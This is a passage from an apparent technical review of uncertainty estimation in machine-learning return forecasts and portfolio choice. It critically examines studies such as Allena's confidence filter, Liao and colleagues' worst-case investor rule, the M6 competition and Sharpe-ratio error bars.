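Confidence clearly carries some information, but scores rise with confidence partly because the most confident forecasts include more cases in which the price really moved, and random guessing would also score better on those forecasts. Edward Manoharan and colleagues therefore also scored only the largest third of moves, where guessing gets about 0.5. Five seconds ahead, the most confident 1% of forecasts scored 0.88 for falls and 0.83 for rises, compared with 0.69 and 0.63 for the most confident half. This is better evidence that ranking forecasts by confidence works, although a trader cannot know in advance which moves will be large.

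The 68% intervals contained 68% of outcomes when the seven currencies were pooled, but coverage for individual currencies was off by nearly 5 percentage points on average. A trader who sizes positions by dividing by these variances would bet too much on some currencies and too little on others. The 95% intervals contained only 90–91% of outcomes, because large moves are more common than under a normal distribution.

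Edward Manoharan and colleagues did not compare their network with dropout, an ensemble or a simple threshold on the probabilities of the network they started from. They also did not simulate trading or make any claim about profits.

As with time-series foundation models, a network with fixed weights may already do much of the Bayesian averaging that matters here. *What Do Foundation Models for Market Microstructure Learn?* (2026) reports an experiment on synthetic order books with known parameters. The trained model's forecasts matched the exact Bayesian forecast for one family of markets where that forecast can be calculated. A posterior over weights might still help when a real market differs from every market in the training data.

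### Daily bets on share indices

Daily trading offers far fewer examples, so epistemic uncertainty should matter more. *An Uncertainty Estimation Model for Algorithmic Trading Agent*, by Wang, Henderson and Fan, tests a proxy for epistemic uncertainty on the S&P 500 from 1969 to 2020. One network forecasts the next day's index, and a second tries to reconstruct the inputs from the first network's hidden layer. Inputs unlike the training data should be hard to reconstruct, so the reconstruction error is used as the uncertainty score. The program trades one unit of the index in the predicted direction on days when the score is below a threshold.

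They compared this with a Gaussian process, which is Bayesian but not a neural network. The Gaussian process forecast the index more accurately in five of seven periods, but the reconstruction error tracked the size of forecast errors better in five of the seven. Each period had two trading tests, one in a recession and one in an expansion, and the trading program based on the reconstruction error made more money in 11 of the 14.

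However, Wang and colleagues chose the threshold that gave each method its highest profit, provided that it led to a trade on at least 5% of days, and they included no trading costs. The profits therefore show what a trader could have made with hindsight, and some are hard to believe even so. In the most recent expansion, the annualised profit of $27,313 implies an average of about $108 on each day with a trade. The index stayed below 3,400, so that is an average gain of more than 3% on at least 5% of days, and the S&P 500 rarely moved that much in an expansion.

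*Trading Confidence* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns a trading policy by trial and error on past prices. The researchers gave the program three extra inputs: the reconstruction error, the variance from Monte Carlo dropout and a signal they call aleatoric uncertainty. Across five American indices and four recessions, it returned 21.7% on average with a Sharpe ratio of 1.50, compared with 3.2% and 0.23 without the extra inputs.

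The comparison does not isolate the effect of uncertainty, because the third signal is largely a price forecast. An LSTM predicts the next three closing prices, and four indicators measure their trend. The signal is 1 if at least three indicators point up, −1 if at least three point down and 0 otherwise. The indicators are not very independent, since one is the total change along the predicted path and another is the average daily change. A fair baseline would be a program that receives the trend signal but neither of the other two. The test periods are also short, since each covers only the last 70% of a recession, and the 2020 recession lasted two months.

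## Choosing stocks and weights by the precision of forecasts

An investor who trades once a month has far less data than a high-frequency trader. Sixty years of history contain only 720 months, and the thousands of stocks traded each month tend to rise and fall together. Uncertainty about a stock's expected return is therefore large compared with the expected return itself, so estimating uncertainty about a network's weights should be at least as useful here as anywhere else in finance.

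Researchers usually test monthly forecasts with a long-short portfolio. A network predicts the next month's return for every stock. The investor buys the tenth of stocks with the highest predictions and sells short the tenth with the lowest, which means borrowing the shares, selling them and buying them back later. The investor puts equal sums on each side, so movements of the whole market mostly cancel out. If the top tenth gains 1.5% and the bottom tenth loses 1%, the portfolio earns 2.5%.

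Within each tenth, the investor can invest the same amount in every stock (equal weights) or in proportion to each company's market value (value weights). Equal weights put a lot of money into tiny companies, whose shares are expensive to trade, so value-weighted results are usually more realistic.

The sort ignores the precision of forecasts, so two stocks with forecasts of 3% rank equally even if one forecast has a standard error of 0.5% and the other has a standard error of 4%.

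### What an imprecise forecast costs

Allena (2020), in *Confident Risk Premiums and Investments using Machine Learning Uncertainties*, works out the cost for two stocks. Their true expected returns differ by Δ, and each forecast has an independent normal error with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The investor buys the stock with the higher forecast and shorts the other, which earns Δ if the order is right and loses Δ if it is wrong. The difference between the forecasts has mean Δ and standard deviation √2σ, so the order is right with probability Φ(Δ/(√2σ)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The expected gain is

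Δ × [2Φ(Δ/(√2σ)) − 1]

With a true difference of 1% a month, the results are:

| Standard deviation of forecast errors | Chance of the right order | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 92% | 0.84% |
| 1% | 76% | 0.52% |
| 2% | 64% | 0.28% |

In the study described below, the average standard error was 1.06% a month, and it rose to 2.31% during shocks such as the 1987 crash and the failure of Lehman Brothers. By the formula, a true difference of 1% would be worth 0.50% in an average month but only 0.24% during a shock.

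Allena also simulated 200 stocks, half with a true monthly return of 3% and half with −3%. Forecast errors had a standard deviation of about 3% for half of each group and 14% for the rest. Buying the half of the stocks with the higher forecasts and shorting the rest earned 2.46% a month, out of a possible 6%. Keeping only the half of the positions with the more confident forecasts raised this to 4.18%, while the other half earned 0.74%.

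### Keeping only the confident forecasts

Allena then tried the idea on American stocks, using monthly returns from 1957 to 2016 and 176 predictors, such as company size and recent returns. The network had three small hidden layers. Allena retrained it every year and tested it on returns from 1987 to 2016. Allena used the spread of 100 Monte Carlo dropout passes as each stock's standard error. This spread reflects uncertainty about the expected return but not the much larger noise in the return itself.

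Confidence is the absolute value of the forecast divided by its standard error. The confident strategy first picks the top and bottom tenths by forecast, as usual, and then keeps only the most confident tenth of each. With more than 6,000 stocks in an average month, that leaves about 60 on each side. The table gives average monthly returns before costs, with annualised Sharpe ratios in brackets. The matched portfolio ignores confidence but has the same average predicted return as the confident strategy.

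| Stocks and weights | Ordinary long-short | Least confident tenth | Matched | Most confident tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, equal weights | 2.52% (1.50) | 2.35% (1.18) | 3.07% (1.58) | 3.61% (1.75) |
| All, value weights | 1.48% (0.90) | 1.31% (0.55) | 1.73% (0.90) | 2.21% (1.09) |
| Larger stocks, equal weights | 1.66% (0.99) | 1.50% (0.73) | 1.83% (1.02) | 2.25% (1.22) |
| Larger stocks, value weights | 1.42% (0.85) | 1.25% (0.57) | 1.58% (0.87) | 2.07% (1.00) |

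"Larger stocks" excludes companies small enough to fall in the bottom fifth of the New York Stock Exchange by size. The confident strategy had the highest return and Sharpe ratio in every row. Its advantage remained after adjusting for six standard risk factors, including company size and momentum, the tendency of stocks that have recently done well to keep doing well.

The matched column is the fairer comparison, because dividing by the standard error favours stocks with large forecasts. With equal weights, the confident strategy earned 1.09 percentage points more a month than the ordinary one, and about half of that came from choosing more extreme forecasts. Precision accounts for the other half, and for most of the improvement in the Sharpe ratio. The Sharpe ratio rose by less than the return because a portfolio of so few stocks is more volatile (about 25% a year, against 20%).

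Trading costs reduce the gain further, because the confident strategy replaces more of its holdings each month. Allena estimates these costs roughly, by deducting 0.5% for every 100% of turnover. With equal weights, this leaves 2.7% a month for the confident strategy and 1.9% for the ordinary one. With value weights, it leaves 1.3% and 0.8%. (Allena's text attaches two of these figures to the wrong portfolios.) The estimate applies the same rate to every stock, so it probably understates the confident strategy's costs, since the network was most confident about small companies, which usually cost more to trade.

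Allena replaced the dropout standard errors with each stock's past volatility, excluding movements shared with the market, and found no improvement on the ordinary portfolio. So the dropout estimates contain information that past volatility does not. But sorting all stocks once by the ratio of forecast to standard error, instead of sorting twice, gave only about the same Sharpe ratio as the ordinary portfolio. That is a little worrying, because the benefit depends on how one uses the standard errors. Another natural alternative would be to shrink each forecast towards zero according to its standard error and then sort once.

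The size of dropout's error bars may be unreliable, for the reasons given in earlier sections. This strategy is fairly robust to that because it uses only the ranking of the error bars. Doubling every standard error would leave the portfolio unchanged.

### The same filter on a linear model

Allena repeated the exercise with a linear regression on 15 company characteristics, following a 2015 model by Jonathan Lewellen. With equal weights, the confidence filter raised the monthly return from 1.80% to 2.62%, but volatility rose nearly in proportion, so the Sharpe ratio only went from 1.41 to 1.42. With value weights, the Sharpe ratio fell from 0.90 to 0.89.

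The explanation Allena offers is the split of a forecast's expected squared error into three parts:

squared bias + variance + noise

Bias is the error that remains even with unlimited data, because the model has the wrong form. Variance is the error from estimating the weights on a limited sample, and a standard error measures only variance. A model that forecasts zero for every stock has a standard error of zero but is still wrong about nearly all of them. A linear model with few inputs is closer to that extreme than a flexible network.

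Forecast accuracy fits this account. Allena sorted stocks into tenths by confidence and measured R², the share of squared returns that the forecasts explain. For the network, R² rose steadily from 0.81% in the least confident tenth to 2.21% in the most confident. For the linear model, it rose to 0.93% in the seventh tenth but was only 0.41% in the most confident.

The network's forecasts are biased, though. Its confident equal-weighted portfolio had a predicted return of 1.97% a month and earned 3.61%, a gap of more than four standard errors. The network apparently understated the differences between the best and worst stocks. This error doesn't change the ranking, so it does little harm here, but it would matter to an investor who used the forecasts to decide how much to bet.

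The network's confidence also indicated when it was worth using. Over all stocks, its value-weighted portfolio earned 0.38 percentage points a month more than the linear model's, a difference that could be due to chance. Among the tenth of stocks that the network forecast most confidently, it earned 0.82 points more. Among the least confident tenth, the linear model earned 1.2 points more. An investor could therefore use the network where it is confident and the linear model elsewhere, much as a forecaster can abstain on hard cases and pass them to an expert.

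### Confidence intervals without a posterior

In *The Uncertainty of Machine Learning Predictions in Asset Pricing*, Liao, Neuhierl and colleagues (2025) get standard errors for a neural network without Bayesian inference. They start from the fact that stocks move together, so a month in which the whole market falls affects thousands of returns but is closer to one piece of evidence than to thousands.

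Ignoring the correlation between stocks can make a standard error far too small. Suppose we estimate the market's average monthly return from 360 months of data on 6,000 stocks. Each stock's return has a standard deviation of 15%, and the shock common to all stocks has a standard deviation of 4.5%. Treating all 2.16 million returns as independent gives a standard error of 0.01%. The common shock alone gives 4.5%/√360, or 0.24%, more than twenty times as large. Allena's derivation assumes that surprises are independent across stocks, although the resulting intervals were also well calibrated in a simulation with correlated surprises.

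Liao and colleagues propose two methods. The first rests on a theorem that, in large samples, a neural network's forecast errors have the same distribution as those of a regression on sine and cosine functions of the inputs. The regression's standard error has a formula, so the method forecasts with the network and uses the regression's standard error for that forecast. The theorem requires that the network not be too large for its data.

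The second method is a bootstrap that avoids training many networks from scratch:

1. Multiply all the forecast errors of one month by the same random number, with a new number for each month.
2. Add the results to the network's fitted returns to make an artificial dataset.
3. Starting from the trained network, train on the artificial data for another ten passes.
4. Repeat many times and use the spread of the resulting forecasts.

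Using one random number for all stocks in a month preserves the shocks they share. When Liao and colleagues drew a separate number for every stock in simulated data, the bootstrap vastly understated the uncertainty. An ensemble whose members differ only in their random initialization would presumably understate it too, since all its members are trained on the same months.

### The worst-case investor

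Liao and colleagues use the intervals in a rule for an uncertainty-averse investor, who plans for the worst expected return inside the interval instead of averaging over the possible ones. Lorenzo Garlappi, Raman Uppal and Tan Wang introduced this approach to portfolio choice in 2007.

For a single stock, let ẑ be the forecast return above the risk-free rate, σ² the variance of the return, γ the investor's aversion to risk and ω the position, which is negative for a short sale. The true expected return μ can lie anywhere within q of the forecast, where q is a multiple of the standard error. The investor solves

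max_ω min_μ [ωμ − (γ/2)ω²σ²], with |μ − ẑ| ≤ q

For an investor who buys, the worst case is μ = ẑ − q. For one who sells short, it is μ = ẑ + q. Either way the worst case costs q for each unit held, so the problem becomes

max_ω [ωẑ − q|ω| − (γ/2)ω²σ²]

For a positive position, the derivative is ẑ − q − γσ²ω, which is zero at ω = (ẑ − q)/(γσ²). If ẑ is below q, this is negative, contradicting the assumption that the investor buys. The same reasoning applies to short sales, so the best position is

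- (ẑ − q)/(γσ²) if ẑ is above q
- (ẑ + q)/(γσ²) if ẑ is below −q
- zero otherwise.

The investor holds a stock only if its forecast exceeds the chosen multiple of its standard error, and then holds less than the ordinary position of ẑ/(γσ²). With normal errors, intervals at the 25%, 50% and 75% confidence levels correspond to multiples of 0.32, 0.67 and 1.15. If a stock has a forecast of 0.5% a month and a standard error of 0.5%, the investor holds 68% of the ordinary position at the 25% level, 33% at the 50% level and nothing at the 75% level.

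A Bayesian investor would also shrink the position, as in the earlier example of a daily bet, but never exactly to zero. The worst-case rule comes from an aversion to unknown odds, which expected utility leaves out, so how well the rule performs is not evidence about Bayesian averaging.

With many stocks, Liao and colleagues prove that the worst-case portfolio minimises

(γ/2) ω′Σω − Σᵢ ωᵢẑᵢ + Σᵢ qᵢ|ωᵢ|

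where ω is now the list of positions and the Σ in the first term is the covariance matrix of returns. This is a form of the lasso, a common statistical method that sets many coefficients to exactly zero. It gives an economic reason for a penalty that investors had previously justified on practical grounds, and it fixes the size of the penalty for each stock.

### How much of the safety is lower exposure

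They tested the rule on the 500 largest American companies with 20 years of history, from 1983 to 2021. The network used 123 company characteristics, and the error bar was the larger of the two methods' estimates. Maximum drawdown is the largest fall from a peak to a later low.

| Portfolio | Annual return above risk-free | Volatility | Sharpe ratio | Maximum drawdown | Typical share of stocks with no position |
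|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 10.5% | 15.3% | 0.69 | 54% | 0% |
| Ordinary mean-variance | 30.4% | 26.3% | 1.15 | 68% | 0% |
| Worst case, 25% interval | 18.9% | 15.9% | 1.19 | 49% | 39% |
| Worst case, 50% interval | 10.7% | 8.7% | 1.24 | 27% | 71% |
| Worst case, 75% interval | 4.7% | 4.3% | 1.11 | 11% | 90% |

Most of the fall in drawdown from 68% to 27% came from taking smaller positions. The worst-case rule shrinks every position, which cut volatility to a third, and Liao and colleagues did not scale the portfolios back up to equal risk. An investor who put a third of the money in the ordinary portfolio and the rest in Treasury bills would have had the same 8.7% volatility, earned about 10.0% above the risk-free rate and, by rough arithmetic, had a drawdown of around 30%. Using the standard errors therefore added a worthwhile gain of about 0.7 percentage points a year at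 equal risk.

For the 750 largest companies, the 50% interval raised the Sharpe ratio from 1.07 to 1.18, and for the 1,000 largest from 1.16 to 1.46. The 75% interval lowered the ratio in all three groups, to as little as 0.82, compared with 1.07. Its multiple of 1.15 is far less strict than the 1.96 of an ordinary significance test, so an investor who required statistical significance for each stock would probably have done even worse.

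### Buying only significant forecasts

A second application avoids the exposure problem. Many mutual funds cannot sell short, so Liao and colleagues also formed fully invested portfolios of the K stocks with the highest forecasts. One version included only stocks whose forecasts were significantly above zero.

Testing thousands of stocks produces many false positives, so they used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false positives among the stocks that pass. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is below its rank times α/R, where R is the number of stocks and α the limit, and accepts every stock up to and including that one. With 3,000 stocks and a limit of 5%, the threshold for the p-value ranked 100th is about 0.0017, which corresponds to a forecast about 2.9 standard errors above zero.

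The table shows returns in percent a year above the risk-free rate, with Sharpe ratios in brackets, and excludes the smallest quarter of companies. The third method applies the same test to each stock's average past return instead of the network's forecast.

| Stocks held | Highest forecasts | Highest significant forecasts | Test on past returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 26.9% (0.81) | 29.2% (1.09) | 23.9% (0.92) |
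| 200 | 23.7% (0.85) | 27.2% (1.13) | 21.7% (0.96) |
| 500 | 20.8% (0.93) | 25.2% (1.10) | 19.3% (0.97) |

This is better evidence for precision than the drawdown figures, because requiring significance can only lower the average forecast of a portfolio of a given size, yet the portfolio earned more. The comparison at 500 stocks is less clean. The significant portfolio's best and worst months are identical at 200 and 500 stocks, which suggests that no more than 200 stocks passed the test in those months, so it was often smaller and more selective than the portfolio it was compared with. The test on past returns, the simplest alternative here, also gave a higher Sharpe ratio than choosing the highest forecasts alone, but lower returns.

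### A Gaussian process on the same market

Filipović and Pasricha (2022), in *Empirical Asset Pricing via Ensemble Gaussian Process Regression*, used a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions whose posterior has an exact formula when the noise is Gaussian. The formula becomes impractical beyond several thousand observations, so they fitted a separate process to each month's stocks and averaged 95 of them, giving more weight to those with smaller errors in the most recent month. They used American stocks with 94 characteristics and the same test period as Allena, 1987 to 2016.

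They compared several ways of weighting the stocks within the top and bottom tenths. The most elaborate chooses weights w to maximise

w′s − (ζ/2) w′Σ̂w

where s measures how far each forecast lies beyond the weakest one in its tenth, Σ̂ is the covariance matrix of the epistemic uncertainty and ζ is the investor's aversion to it. The table shows the long-short portfolios.

| Weights within each tenth | Annual return | Volatility | Sharpe ratio |
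|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 42% | 17% | 2.44 |
| Company value | 19% | 21% | 0.91 |
| Lowest uncertainty | 28% | 12% | 2.40 |
| Strength of forecast | 71% | 24% | 2.98 |
| Forecast and uncertainty, ζ = 20 | 59% | 17% | 3.44 |

Uncertainty on its own did not improve on equal weights, but combining it with the strength of the forecast raised the Sharpe ratio from 2.98 to 3.44. This gain depends on ζ, which an investor would have had to choose beforehand. With ζ = 1, the Sharpe ratio was 1.88, well below that of the forecast alone, and very large values bring it back towards the 2.40 of the lowest-uncertainty portfolio. The drop to 0.91 with value weights suggests that much of the profit came from small companies.

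The covariance matrix leaves out the noise in returns, which is most of the risk an investor bears. Even so, the lowest-uncertainty portfolio was much less volatile than the equal-weighted one, so the process may have been selecting low-volatility stocks. A comparison with a portfolio weighted by past volatility would test this.

A result from Filipović and Pasricha supports Allena's explanation of why the linear model failed. They also ran the Gaussian process with a kernel that allows only linear relationships, and measured how well each version predicted the returns of all ten groups of stocks. Moving from equal to lowest-uncertainty weights raised R² from 8.0% to 13.4% for the flexible version but lowered it from 7.0% to 2.2% for the linear one.

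### Bayesian networks for whole portfolios

The studies discussed so far forecast each stock and then build a portfolio. *Quantifying Uncertainty of Portfolios using Bayesian Neural Networks* (2024) instead forecasts the distribution of a whole portfolio's daily return, from which an investor can calculate any measure of risk. The portfolio held equal amounts of 29 exchange-traded funds and a risk-free asset between 2005 and 2020. Bayesian recurrent networks estimated its risk better than the benchmark, but the results varied with the network's design and the approximation to the posterior, especially in larger models. Simple recurrent networks were more stable than LSTMs. The portfolio's weights were fixed in advance, so the study tests how well the networks measure risk, not whether their forecasts improve investment decisions.

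Chattopadhyay (2026), in *Portfolio Optimization Proxies under Label Scarcity and Regime Shifts*, trained networks to choose portfolio weights by imitating a conventional optimiser. Each week the optimiser found the portfolio of 36 funds and stocks with the smallest average loss in the worst 5% of scenarios, and the networks learned to reproduce its choices from 576 inputs. Only 104 real weeks had an optimiser's solution, so Chattopadhyay added 323 simulated ones. In the main versions, training to match the optimiser alternated with training directly on tail losses.

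The Bayesian student used factorised variational inference and averaged the portfolios from 20 draws of its network weights. The Bayes act instead averages the forecasts and then picks the best portfolio. Averaging portfolios smooths them, and the Bayesian student's weekly turnover was 11.9%, against 23.6% for an ordinary student with the same training. At 0.1% per unit traded, that saves about 0.6% a year. An ordinary student trained only on the teacher's answers had a turnover of 8.6%, so a Bayesian network is not necessary to reduce trading.

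On simulated markets, the ordinary student had a higher Sharpe ratio than the Bayesian student, 1.52 against 1.22, and outperformed it in 14 of the 15 runs. Two classical methods that need no training also beat the Bayesian student, with ratios of 1.69 for mean-variance optimisation and 1.30 for the minimum-variance portfolio.

On real prices from 2022 to 2026, with trading costs, the order reversed. The Bayesian student scored 2.44 and the ordinary one 1.92 on the assets they had trained on, but this period overlaps the training data. On a second set of 36 assets, about 40% of which resembled the first, the scores were 1.94 and 1.68, though another table in the paper gives 1.53 and 1.15 for what appears to be the same test. The Bayesian student leads in both versions, but the second test covers the same years as the first, so only the assets are new.

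These Sharpe ratios also include the risk-free return, which the usual definition subtracts. If the risk-free rate is 4% and a portfolio's volatility is 8%, this raises the ratio by 0.5. The real-market tables include only the four students, without the teacher or the classical portfolios, so they do not show whether the Bayesian student would have beaten the minimum-variance portfolio.

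## How far the trading results can be trusted

Nearly all the trading results so far come from backtests, in which a researcher applies a strategy to past prices. The researcher can see how those prices moved, can try many versions of the strategy and pays only the costs that the simulation includes. Live tests remove the first of these advantages, because the researcher can't see future prices.

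### The M6 competition

The largest public live test of forecasts and portfolios together is the M6 competition, which ran from February 2022 to February 2023 with $300,000 in prizes. Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues (2023), in *The M6 forecasting competition*, chose 100 assets, half of them large American companies and half exchange-traded funds. Twelve times, at four-week intervals, teams submitted the probability that each asset's return would rank in each fifth of the 100, and the share of their money they would put in each asset, long or short.

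The forecast score was the ranked probability score (RPS), a relative of the CRPS for ordered categories:

RPS = (1/5) Σⱼ (Qⱼ − Fⱼ)²

Here Fⱼ is the forecast probability that the asset lands in fifth j or lower, and Qⱼ is 1 if it did and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who gives every fifth a 20% chance scores 0.16. The portfolio score was the information ratio (IR), the total return divided by the standard deviation of daily returns. Dividing the IR by √240, or 15.5, gives roughly the usual annual Sharpe ratio over the 240 trading days.

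| | Forecasts (RPS) | Portfolios (IR) |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 0.16 (equal probabilities) | 0.453 (equal long positions) |
| Average team | 0.179 | −3.09 |
| Teams that beat the benchmark overall | 38 of 163 | 47 of 163 |
| Teams that beat it in all 12 periods | 3 | 0 |

Eleven teams beat both benchmarks. If forecasting and investing were unrelated, one would expect 38 × 47/163, which is also 11.

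The correlation between forecast and return scores was 0.04 among the 138 teams whose forecasts were not copies of the benchmark. Makridakis and colleagues found a correlation of 0.7 among the best fifth of teams by combined rank, but selecting teams this way distorts the result, because a team with mediocre forecasts can enter that group only if its returns were excellent, and vice versa.

### Why the link was weak

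The organisers' explanation is that most teams treated the two tasks separately. Each task had its own prizes, so a team could ignore the other. Many teams also lost interest, and 39 of the 163 made only one submission, at the start. When the organisers presented the results, some in the audience suggested that participants had skipped the forecasts and only invested. Makridakis and colleagues reply that every investment implies a forecast, even if nobody writes it down.

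*Quasi-average predictions and regression to the trend* (Vilar, 2024) gives a different reason. Vilar came fifth overall with forecasts close to long-run averages, and called the improvement over the benchmark "largely non-actionable". Stocks are more volatile than funds, so they land more often in both the top and the bottom fifth. Suppose the chances of landing in each of the five groups are 28%, 16%, 12%, 16% and 28% for every stock, and 12%, 24%, 28%, 24% and 12% for every fund. A forecaster who knows only this cannot tell which assets to buy, but has an expected RPS of 0.1568, close to the competition's best score of 0.1565.

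The organisers also tested how teams would have done if they had invested according to their forecasts. They combined each submission's probabilities with the organisers' own estimates of volatility and correlation, then built the portfolio with the highest expected Sharpe ratio, aiming for the risk the team had actually taken. The table groups submissions by how well their forecasts ranked the assets. It gives annualised median returns and ordinary Sharpe-type ratios, and the last row is a simple average of the five groups.

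| Correlation of forecasts with later returns | Return, submitted | Return, rebuilt | Ratio, submitted | Ratio, rebuilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.24 | −12.4% | −20.9% | −1.4 | −2.8 |
| −0.08 | −5.2% | −7.9% | −0.8 | −1.2 |
| 0.00 | 2.5% | −0.1% | 0.5 | −0.1 |
| 0.08 | 4.7% | 8.3% | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| 0.22 | 16.5% | 25.4% | 2.5 | 4.3 |
| Average | 1.2% | 1.0% | 0.3 | 0.4 |

Makridakis and colleagues stress the gains in the last two groups, but the gains and losses roughly cancel, and nobody could know beforehand which group a forecast would be in. Rebuilding made returns depend more on the forecasts, which contained almost no information on average.

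M6 is weak evidence against acting on uncertainty, because most teams did not do so systematically and those who tried would have been working with overconfident forecasts. Even among the 38 teams that beat the forecasting benchmark, outcomes given a probability above 30% happened less often than forecast. A well-calibrated forecaster with no information about direction would have held small positions, and the ten best forecasters did take less risk than average. M6 is better evidence against the common assumption in the machine-learning literature that forecasts with better probability scores will make money.

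### Luck among the winners

The best M6 portfolios returned about 30% in a year when the benchmark gained 0.5%. Staněk (2024), in *M6 Investment Challenge*, found no evidence that the teams' expected Sharpe ratios differed (p = 0.926). In simulations where 163 teams picked positions at random, the cutoff for the top 1% averaged an information ratio of 29.8, compared with 26.2 in the real competition.

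Some teams may still have had skill that one year was too short to reveal. In Staněk's simulations, a team able to earn almost twice the market's risk-adjusted return finished in the top ten only 15% of the time. The International Institute of Forecasters, in *Announcing the M6 Forecasting Competition* (2022), warned before the start that a year would not properly account for rare, extreme returns.

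The prizes also rewarded taking different positions from most teams, whether or not those positions were good investments. Most teams bought more than they sold short, so a team that did the opposite would finish near the top or the bottom. Staněk calculated the portfolio most likely to come first. It won three times as often as a random portfolio, despite a negative expected return. In the real competition, only one of the 25 top-five places across the quarterly and overall rankings went to a team with an above-median share of long positions.

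Following past winners did not help much either. In *Benchmarking M6 competitors*, Schneider, Rankin and colleagues (2025) built strategies from the teams with the best and worst recent results and concluded that skill was hard to identify.

### The error bar on a Sharpe ratio

A Sharpe ratio is an estimate from a limited record, and papers often print it without an error bar. If returns are independent and normally distributed, the standard error of a ratio S measured over T periods is approximately

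√((1 + S²/2) / T)

Andrew Lo published this formula in 2002. The 1 comes from uncertainty about the mean return, since the average of T returns has a standard deviation of σ/√T, and the ratio divides this by σ. The S²/2 comes from uncertainty about σ, whose relative error is about 1/√(2T).

Suppose a strategy has an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.4 over five months, or 105 trading days. The standard error of the annual ratio is about 1 divided by the square root of the number of years, which here is 1/√(105/252) = 1.55, so the 95% interval runs from −1.6 to 4.4. Recording returns every minute would not narrow the interval, because the standard error depends on the length of the period and not on how often returns are sampled.

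Differences between similar strategies are easier to measure because much of the luck is common to both. If their returns have a correlation of ρ, the standard error of the difference between their annual Sharpe ratios is about √(2(1 − ρ)/years), which is 0.22 for ρ = 0.99 and five months of data. In the Eurodollar test, adding the dropout variance changed the Sharpe ratio by at most 0.03. If those ratios are annual, the correlation would have to exceed 0.9999 for a change of 0.03 to be two standard errors.

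Allena's test is far better because it covered 30 years. The confidence filter raised the equal-weighted Sharpe ratio from 1.50 to 1.75. If the two portfolios had a correlation of 0.8, the standard error of that difference would be about 0.13. The gain would then be about two standard errors, without adjusting for how many filters Allena considered.

The same arithmetic applies to results computed on M6 data after the competition ended. *Single-stage portfolio optimization with automated machine learning for M6* (2025) reports an IR of 5.045, compared with 0.453 for the benchmark and an average of −3.421 for the live teams. The first two figures convert to Sharpe ratios of 0.33 and 0.03, with a standard error of about 1, and the method's designers already had the year's prices.

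### When a network chose the portfolio

Lo's formula accounts for chance variation in a strategy's returns. Barendse and Cheng (2026), in *Sharpe Ratio Inference after Machine Learning*, instead ask what Sharpe ratio a portfolio rule would have if the investor knew the true expected returns given the same inputs. A network only estimates those expected returns, so its errors distort the estimate of that Sharpe ratio.

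An investor whose position equals the forecast m̂ earns an average profit of m̂ × m when the true expected return is m. With perfect knowledge, the average profit would be m². If m is 1 and the forecast is 1.1, the ordinary estimate of that perfect-knowledge profit averages 1.1 instead of 1. Barendse and Cheng's correction subtracts m̂(m̂ − r), where r is the realised return. On average this takes off 1.1 × 0.1 = 0.11, leaving 0.99. For a forecast error of e, the ordinary estimate is off by m × e and the corrected one by −e², so in this example a 10% error becomes a 1% error. They make a similar correction for the variance.

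Without a bias correction, more data can make the confidence interval less reliable. If forecast errors shrink like T^(−1/3), which is slower than sampling error shrinks, the bias measured in standard errors grows like T^(1/6). With the correction, it shrinks like T^(−1/6). Having thousands of stocks per month may not solve the problem, because common inputs such as market volatility take only one value each month.

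Barendse and Cheng applied the method to the setting of an influential 2020 study by Gu, Kelly and Xiu, which forecast US stock returns with several kinds of machine learning. The strongest long-short portfolios still beat the market significantly, but no strategy that moved in and out of the whole market did, with or without the correction. The correction changed the estimated ratios little, but it made some intervals much wider and others narrower.

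This supports the view that the inputs contain useful information, but it doesn't show what a particular fitted network will earn. To estimate that, an investor still needs to apply the ordinary formula to new returns.

### The best of many strategies

Both error bars assume that the researcher tested one strategy. If a researcher tries N strategies whose true Sharpe ratios are zero and reports the best, the reported ratio is the largest of N chance results. The table gives its expected value when the strategies are independent.

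| Strategies tried | Five months of data | One year | 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.4 | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| 100 | 3.9 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 5.0 | 3.2 | 0.6 |

A trading rule with three cutoffs and ten candidate values for each has 1,000 versions. These versions are similar, so the inflation is smaller than in the last row, but not zero. The profits that Wang and colleagues reported for the S&P 500 are inflated in this way, and those in *BDLOB* may be. Choosing the cutoffs on earlier data and running the test only once avoids the problem.

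Trading costs are easier to account for than luck, but they more often make a strategy unprofitable. A strategy that replaces its whole portfolio every day at a cost of 0.05% pays 12.6% a year, which lowers its Sharpe ratio by 1.26 if its annual volatility is 10%. Unlike bad luck, this loss doesn't average out over a longer record. The M6 competition charged no fees, as Vilar points out, and most teams still lost to the benchmark.

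A long record also helps only if the strategy's true Sharpe ratio stays the same. Makridakis and colleagues give the example of Berkshire Hathaway, Warren Buffett's company, which beat the S&P 500 by a wide margin from 1965 to 2002. Between 2003 and 2022, its performance did not differ significantly from the index's.

### Many strategies on one foundation model

Pretrained forecasting models add a new risk, because traders who adapt the same model may all make the same mistake. In *Trading with the Devil*, Zhang (2025) fine-tuned five time-series foundation models, including TimesFM and Chronos, on one-second prices of American shares and cryptocurrencies from January 2023 to January 2025. Zhang then created many strategies from each model by varying the signal threshold and the rules for cutting losses and taking profits.

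Strategies built on the same foundation model had similar average returns and volatility, and the results for different foundation models overlapped. Results varied more among strategies built on LSTMs and other conventional networks. Larger versions of Chronos had higher returns and lower volatility, but they take longer to produce a forecast, which matters when trading at this speed.

Zhang interprets the clustering as shared risk, but the clusters do not measure the correlation between the strategies' returns, which would be the evidence for it. Two strategies can have the same average return and volatility and still lose money on different days.

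Zhang also used Monte Carlo dropout to try to separate shared from avoidable risk, by analogy with a standard finance model in which only risk shared with the whole market earns a reward. In this analogy, epistemic uncertainty is the shared risk, but the calculation subtracts the dropout variance, which represents that uncertainty, and relates returns to the avoidable risk that is left. The resulting maximum Sharpe ratios, 2.4 to 3.9 for the foundation models, are therefore hard to interpret. They also rest on a backtest that fills every order at the next quoted price.

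Zhang retuned the first TimesFM every week on the latest 12 months of data, but its Sharpe ratio still fell steadily from early 2023 to early 2025. Zhang attributes this to other traders exploiting the same signals. That is plausible, but the release of TimesFM and its successor caused no visible break in the trend, and an unrelated change in the market would look similar. Either way, an average over the two years would overstate what a trader could expect by the end.

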